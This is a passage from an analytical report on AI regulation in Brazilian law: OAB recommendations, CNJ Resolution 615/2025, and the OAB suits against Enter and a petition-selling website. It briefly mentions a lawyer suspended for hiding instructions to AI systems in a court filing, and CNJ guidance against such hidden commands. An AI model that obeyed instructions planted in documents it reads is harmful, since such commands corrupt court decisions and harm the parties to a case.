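However, the duty described in the question is lighter than the one in the recommendation, covers fewer uses and does not require signed consent. Support for a signature at every stage would probably be even lower, but the study does not establish that. Some of the other 63% may have been undecided rather than opposed.

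Support for compulsory data-protection clauses in contracts with digital platforms fell even more steeply, which is more relevant to the rules about suppliers. It fell possibly because participants realised how little power a small practice has to negotiate with a large technology company. Lopes nevertheless reports broad support for digital legal practice.

Stanford's laboratory has used the same method elsewhere. Johnson's *Can Deliberation Revitalize Democracy* describes discussions that lasted 12 hours in total and moved participants towards consensus across party lines. The Brazilian lawyers instead went from broad agreement to an almost even split on contract clauses, an example of how debate can reveal drawbacks that a questionnaire misses.

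The fall on disclosure is unlikely to be due to chance. Even if only 500 people had debated, sampling error would account for a change of about six points, roughly half of what the researchers found. Self-selection is a bigger worry, because Mac Cord reported that participants in the debates would receive an international certificate from Stanford, which may have attracted lawyers already interested in technology. Stanford does not appear to have published its own report, so outsiders cannot yet examine the full question wording, the briefing materials or the number of dropouts.

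### The suspension in Rondônia

The OAB's toughest known response to misuse of AI came in June 2026, when OAB-RO suspended the lawyer accused of hiding instructions to AI systems in a court filing. The suspension did not depend on the recommendation. According to Rondônia Dinâmica, the section's president acted without waiting for the court's formal notice, citing the seriousness of the case and the public reaction. The section also opened disciplinary proceedings. The suspension was provisional, and the section's council still had to ratify it.

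The recommendation does not address attempts to manipulate a court's software. The older duties of good faith and loyalty to the court cover such conduct well enough, and the section acted on them within days.

The main objection to the decision is that it was made too quickly. Article 70 of the Statute lets the section's ethics tribunal suspend a lawyer preventively, but the tribunal must normally hear the lawyer in a special session first. The section president bypassed that hearing by using an emergency power. A suspended lawyer loses clients and income at once, and may later turn out to be innocent. Acting quickly may be justified when a lawyer could repeat the conduct in other cases, but the ethics tribunal should then hear the lawyer within days.

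### Whether the next rule will bind lawyers

Puppe writes that the Stanford survey will inform "future binding professional regulation". Legal 500's *Brazil Is Not Waiting for an AI Act* repeats the point, but it comes from Puppe's own law firm, so it isn't independent confirmation. Puppe advises the Federal Council and is well placed to know its plans, but both articles promote the firm, and a data protection officer does not decide what the council adopts.

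Other accounts are less definite. Mac Cord called the planned rules *diretrizes* (guidelines), a word that also appears in the 2024 recommendation. The regulation that Simonetti foresaw in November, as A Tarde reported, could be a provimento or another recommendation. The council does not appear to have adopted a provimento on lawyers' use of AI or published a draft of one.

The choice would matter most for the consent rule. If the council moved item 4.3.4 into a provimento unchanged, a lawyer who researched a case with AI without a signed consent form would breach the Code of Ethics and could face censure, even if the work was flawless. Puppe says the work for the council treated proportionality as a central principle, with minimum controls that a lawyer working alone can carry out and closer review where confidential data, clients' rights or court filings are involved. Requiring a signature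 for every use of AI would be hard to reconcile with that principle.

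## AI in the courts and in companies that sell legal work

Under Recommendation 001/2024, AI can write a draft as long as a lawyer decides what to argue. The National Council of Justice (CNJ), which makes administrative rules for Brazil's courts, has given judges similar freedom. In both settings a person must make the decision, but outsiders can rarely tell whether that person did more than sign. The OAB has taken part in the committee that oversees the rules for courts. Its state sections have also gone to court against companies, most prominently over Enter, whose software drafts defences for banks and airlines.

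### What judges may do with AI

CNJ's *Resolução nº 615, de 11 de março de 2025* (2025) governs how courts develop and use AI. It replaced a 2020 resolution written before chatbots were in common use. Tamer notes in *Regulação da inteligência artificial no Judiciário brasileiro* (2025) that the new resolution does not cover the Supreme Court, which has its own generative AI tool, MARIA.

The resolution bans courts from using AI to predict from someone's personality or behaviour whether they will commit a crime, to rank people by social situation when weighing their claims, or to recognise emotions from biometric data. It also bans systems whose results nobody can review.

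All other systems are either high-risk or low-risk. A system is high-risk if it weighs evidence, interprets facts as crimes or reaches conclusions about how the law applies to a case. The court must assess the system's impact, audit it periodically and monitor it. Low-risk systems transcribe hearings, remove names from documents, sort cases or look for precedents. Tools that help a judge write a decision are also low-risk, provided the judge gives the instructions, supervises the work and settles the final text.

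Chatbots that draft rulings are difficult to classify. Drafting a ruling on a delayed flight requires applying consumer law to the facts, which seems high-risk, but the draft counts as support if the judge actually makes the decision. The class therefore depends on the judge's conduct as much as on the software. The judge in Maranhão whose output rose to 969 decisions a month would have had about ten minutes for each, assuming eight-hour days. That may be enough for near-identical claims against one airline, but not for most other cases.

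Judges may use commercial chatbots, preferably through access their court provides and monitors. If the court has no suitable tool, they may take out their own subscription. They must be trained first, may not use them for high-risk purposes, and remain fully responsible for every decision.

### The OAB's part in the rules

The CNJ set up a working group on AI in November 2023 and held a public hearing from 25 to 27 September 2024. Its plenary approved a text on 18 February 2025 (CNJ, 2025). A recital credits suggestions from judges, "other actors in the justice system", civil society and experts, but does not name the OAB, so it is hard to trace any clause to the OAB. The OAB had other ways to be heard, because the Constitution gives its president a right to speak at CNJ sessions and lets its Federal Council nominate two of the CNJ's fifteen members, although these two do not act on the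 OAB's instructions.

The OAB's clearest role came afterwards, on the National Committee on Artificial Intelligence in the Judiciary, which the resolution created. As first approved, the committee had 15 members, including representatives of the OAB, the public prosecutors and the public defenders, according to the local news site Itabira Online. It can review how the CNJ classifies risks and can judge, on its own initiative or on request, whether an AI product on the market is suitable for judges and their staff. The OAB could therefore ask the committee to examine a chatbot that handles case files badly, though it would need to persuade the other members.

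In March 2026 the CNJ amended the article on membership. Under the new wording, the CNJ's president appoints full and substitute members by category (CNJ, 2026). The OAB probably kept its place, since dropping it would have been an obvious break with the original design.

The committee's work has also been more routine than its powers suggest. Its agenda for 7 November 2025, in CNJ's *Ata n. 2395889* (2025), covered a proposed course on generative AI, the results of a study of training at the judicial schools, and a circular to the courts about mapping their AI projects. On a subject closer to the OAB's disciplinary work, Gazeta do Povo has reported that the CNJ approved guidance against hidden AI commands in petitions, the conduct that led to the suspension in Rondônia.

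### How many judges use it

About half of the judges who replied to a 2024 CNJ survey had used generative AI. The share is almost certainly higher now, given how quickly use has spread elsewhere. The 2025 mapping should give a better picture of official projects, but a count of projects would miss judges who pay for their own chatbot subscriptions.

Heavy caseloads put pressure on Brazil's courts to use these tools. Assunção (2025), in *A regulação normativa do uso da inteligência artificial*, cites CNJ data showing 83.8 million pending cases at the end of 2023, with new cases up more than 9.4% in a year. But Assunção, a public prosecutor, warns against treating a smaller backlog as the only purpose of digital reform.

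### Judges' duties beside lawyers' duties

The OAB's recommendation, though not binding, asks for more disclosure than the resolution.

| Subject | Judges | Lawyers |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | The judge may choose whether to mention AI in a decision, but the court's system must log the use | Written explanation to the client, who must sign |
| Checking | The judge must interpret, verify and review the output | The lawyer must review it in full before filing |
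| Confidentiality | No secret or sealed material in private tools, unless the court anonymises it or protects it technically | Protect professional secrecy and follow the data protection law |
| Supplier's use of data | No training on court data without express authorisation | Choose a supplier that lets the lawyer exclude data from training |

A woman suing her bank would therefore have to sign a form before her lawyer used a chatbot to research the case, but the judge could use one to help write the ruling without telling her. The CNJ allows this because, if every decision carried an AI label, losing parties would appeal against the label and ignore the reasoning. The internal log at least allows an audit later.

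Even so, a log is of little use to litigants who cannot see it. To understand why a ruling cites a nonexistent precedent or addresses an argument nobody made, they may need to know that the court used a chatbot. The OAB has good grounds to ask the CNJ to give parties access to the log when they can point to such an error. Its request would be stronger if its own consent rule were easier to follow.

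The confidentiality rule for judges is clearer than the one for lawyers. It bars judges from putting a sealed custody file, for example, into an ordinary chatbot. Lawyers have to work out what professional secrecy requires, and much of what is in their files is secret.

### OAB-SP's case against Enter

Enter, founded in 2023, belongs to Talisman AI and is valued at US$1.2 billion. Companies' legal departments use its system, EnterOS, to follow civil and labour cases, spot possible fraud and draft documents. Machado da Costa reported on 1 September 2026 that Enter aimed to save its clients R$2 billion in court awards, and that "the Ordem" had authorised lawsuits against AI companies. "The Ordem" does not necessarily mean the OAB's Federal Council, and OAB-SP alone filed the suit that followed.

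OAB-SP filed its public civil action against Enter on 7 October. According to Folha de S.Paulo's *OAB-SP processa startup jurídica de IA e diz que tecnologia invade atividade* (2026), it argues that Enter performs legal consultancy, advice and management, which the Statute reserves for lawyers. Enter's agents read the case file, extract what the defence needs, compare it with outside data and produce text that a legal department or law firm uses to choose a strategy. OAB-SP also cites a remark by Enter's chief executive, Mateus Costa-Ribeiro, that an AI agent handles every imaginable step of a lawsuit before a human does. OAB-SP calls this a "functional replacement" of the lawyer.

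OAB-SP wanted immediate restrictions on Enter. The company would have to stop advertising its products as substitutes for lawyers or as suppliers of ready-made defences, and stop signing or expanding contracts for strategy or drafting unless a named lawyer was responsible and the system recorded the review. In the longer term, the section wants independent audits every six months for five years and R$1 million in collective damages.

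Enter replies that it is a technology company and does not provide legal services to the public. It says that lawyers hired by its clients run the cases and review, sign and file every document. Enter also objects that OAB-SP never contacted it before suing, although Enter had been discussing AI with the Federal Council for months.

Luís Roberto Barroso, a former Supreme Court justice who sits on Enter's council, had been arguing for the OAB to hire the company, as Machado da Costa reported in *Barroso busca abrir caminho para Enter na OAB* (2026) in August. Barroso was president of the CNJ when it adopted Resolution 615/2025.

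### What the judge decided

On 21 October, Judge Raquel Fernandez Perrini of the 4th Federal Civil Court in São Paulo postponed the urgent requests without imposing either restriction. She did not decide whether OAB-SP was right, though headlines called her ruling a rejection. Folha de S.Paulo's *Justiça rejeita suspensão imediata de serviços de startup jurídica de IA* (2026) reports her reasoning that the restrictions depend on evidence the parties have yet to produce, and that both sides must have a chance to contest that evidence.

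She did find a "plausible controversy" about what Enter does, so she ordered the company to preserve its contracts, the versions of its AI models and its platform's usage logs from January 2024 onwards, with a fine of R$50,000 for each breach. She also asked for data on pay, on how cases reach lawyers and on the criteria for success. Enter does not have to hand the preserved records to OAB-SP for now, and Perrini stressed that the order was not a final judgment on the legality of its business.

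Enter asked Perrini to suspend the lawsuit because of its talks with the Federal Council, but she refused. She cited a council resolution under which settlement negotiations do not prevent court action, even urgent action, and she found no sign of a concluded agreement. She gave the council ten days to explain where the talks stood and admitted OAB-RJ as a co-plaintiff.

The court still has to establish at trial how much of the drafting Enter automates, what human reviewers do, who sets the strategy and how the company deals with law firms. It needs these facts to decide whether the law reserves any of this work for lawyers.

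### Drafting and middlemen

After filing, OAB-SP added a different accusation. It gave the court documents that it believes point to three-way contracts in which Enter assigns cases to law firms, the firms must meet volume and exclusivity requirements, and success fees are shared. The Statute forbids lawyers to obtain work through an agent who takes part of the fee. Some of the documents arrived anonymously, and OAB-SP told the court that nobody had confirmed they were genuine. The judge sealed part of the material.

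This accusation is legally stronger than the one about drafting, but much less well documented. It has little to do with AI, since a company that handed out cases by telephone for a share of the fees would have the same problem. Enter openly describes what its drafting software does, but the OAB's own recommendation lets lawyers work from AI drafts. If a bank's lawyer reads, corrects and signs a draft, it is difficult to see how the company that supplied the software has practised law.

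But a lawyer's signature is weak evidence of how carefully the lawyer read the document. More than 300,000 cases a year pass through EnterOS. Reviewing one document per case would take 50,000 hours at ten minutes each, or roughly 28 lawyers working full time. At an hour each, it would take about 170 lawyers. The usage logs could show which estimate is closer to the actual review time, if they record when a lawyer opened a draft, what changed and when the file left the system. Few corrections might mean that the drafts were good, so the court would also need to look at a sample of them. The preservation order is therefore more valuable to OAB-SP than the talk of a defeat suggests.

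The best argument for the OAB concerns independence. A small firm that depends on one platform for its cases and must meet a quota can hardly reject the platform's strategy. If the platform makes a bad choice, the OAB can punish the lawyer who signed but has no disciplinary power over the company.

Secrecy is a weaker ground against Enter, at least where its clients are concerned. The company holds a SOC 2 security certification, keeps each client's data separate and does not use it to train models. OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to retain none of the data. Banks and airlines have lawyers who can check such promises, but the consumers and workers on the other side of the cases cannot check them. EnterOS compares these people's claims with outside databases to look for "coordinated action between litigants", so an honest customer who used the same lawyer as hundreds of others could come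 under suspicion. OAB-SP is right to raise this, and has asked the court to notify the data protection authority, which is better placed to examine it than a court deciding who may practise law.

Enter's critics and defenders both talk about cost, but they need to specify whose costs they mean. Cheaper defence work helps the companies that Enter serves. Some of the R$2 billion it hopes to save would come from defeating fraud, and the rest would be money that consumers and workers might otherwise have won. Defendants can lawfully try to reduce these payouts, but doing so does not give people more access to justice.

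The charge that the OAB is protecting its members' income also only partly fits this case. Law firms still file the documents, so some gain work from Enter while others lose work to those firms. But the clients are among the largest companies in Brazil, including Itaú, Bradesco and Latam. They need less protection from bad legal advice than almost anyone, so a regulator concerned only with clients would probably have started elsewhere.

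### Rio de Janeiro's restrictions

On the day OAB-SP filed its suit, OAB-RJ won a case that raises the concern about protectionism more sharply. The website Resolve Juizado charged about R$20 to turn a person's account of a dispute into a petition for the small-claims courts, using AI. *Justiça atende OAB-RJ e proíbe site de vender petições a quem processa* (Macia, 2026) reports that a panel of the federal appeals court in Rio voted 3 to 2 to ban the sale of such petitions, on that site or through any other channel, and advertising for them.

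People can bring a case in small-claims court without a lawyer if it is simple and worth less than 20 minimum wages. Ana Tereza Basilio, president of OAB-RJ, argues that people who buy petitions believe they are getting access to justice when they have no qualified help. A badly framed petition can lose a good claim, but many of these buyers would otherwise write the petition alone, and the small-claims law already lets court staff put an oral complaint into writing.

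When the case reached the Superior Court of Justice earlier, Justice Herman Benjamin made a similar point without ruling on the merits. He called it paradoxical to let people file a claim without a lawyer but allow only lawyers to help them write it. His objection seems right. A ban would be easier to defend if OAB-RJ could show that the site's users did worse than people who wrote their own petitions. A narrower order could have required a clear warning, a human contact and refunds for defective petitions. The website's lawyer plans to appeal.

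In November OAB-RJ went further and announced a resolution against technology companies that act as intermediaries for lawyers' services. Machado da Costa, in *OAB-RJ amplia cerco à Enter e anuncia restrições a startups jurídicas* (2026), presents it as an escalation against Enter after OAB-SP's setback in court. OAB-RJ cannot discipline a software company, so its restrictions would work mainly by making lawyers in Rio afraid to accept cases through a platform. They could have that effect well before Perrini decides whether Enter's arrangements are lawful, and the risk would fall on the lawyers, who have the least power to change the contracts.

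### The São Paulo sandbox

Before writing rules on digital platforms that connect lawyers with individual clients, OAB-SP studied them in a regulatory sandbox between 2023 and 2024. Its inspectors worked in two groups, met the companies and wrote reports on Jusbrasil, a legal information site, and RC2-Cognigroup.

They concluded that joining such a platform should not count as touting for clients, as long as the platform is open about what its packages offer and follows the same OAB rules as lawyers. In their report, which OAB-SP's *Projeto Sandbox Regulatório* reproduces, they suggest a seal of approval for platforms that accept accreditation and audits. Their 19 topics for a future rule include keeping platforms out of fee negotiations and payments, and preserving the lawyer's power to decide.

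On 26 November 2024 the rapporteur, Rebeca de Macedo Salmazio, asked the section's council to set up a group to write that rule. Salmazio wanted the result to go to the Federal Council as the basis for a national provimento.

The sandbox and the lawsuit are more consistent than they might seem. The sandbox dealt with platforms on which people find lawyers, not with software that drafts defences for corporations, and its objection to platforms that handle fees is close to what OAB-SP now alleges against Enter. OAB-SP is asking a judge to require a named lawyer, a record of each review and regular audits from Enter alone, after more than 40 large businesses have already built their legal work around its product. An accreditation scheme could have offered the same conditions to every company in advance.
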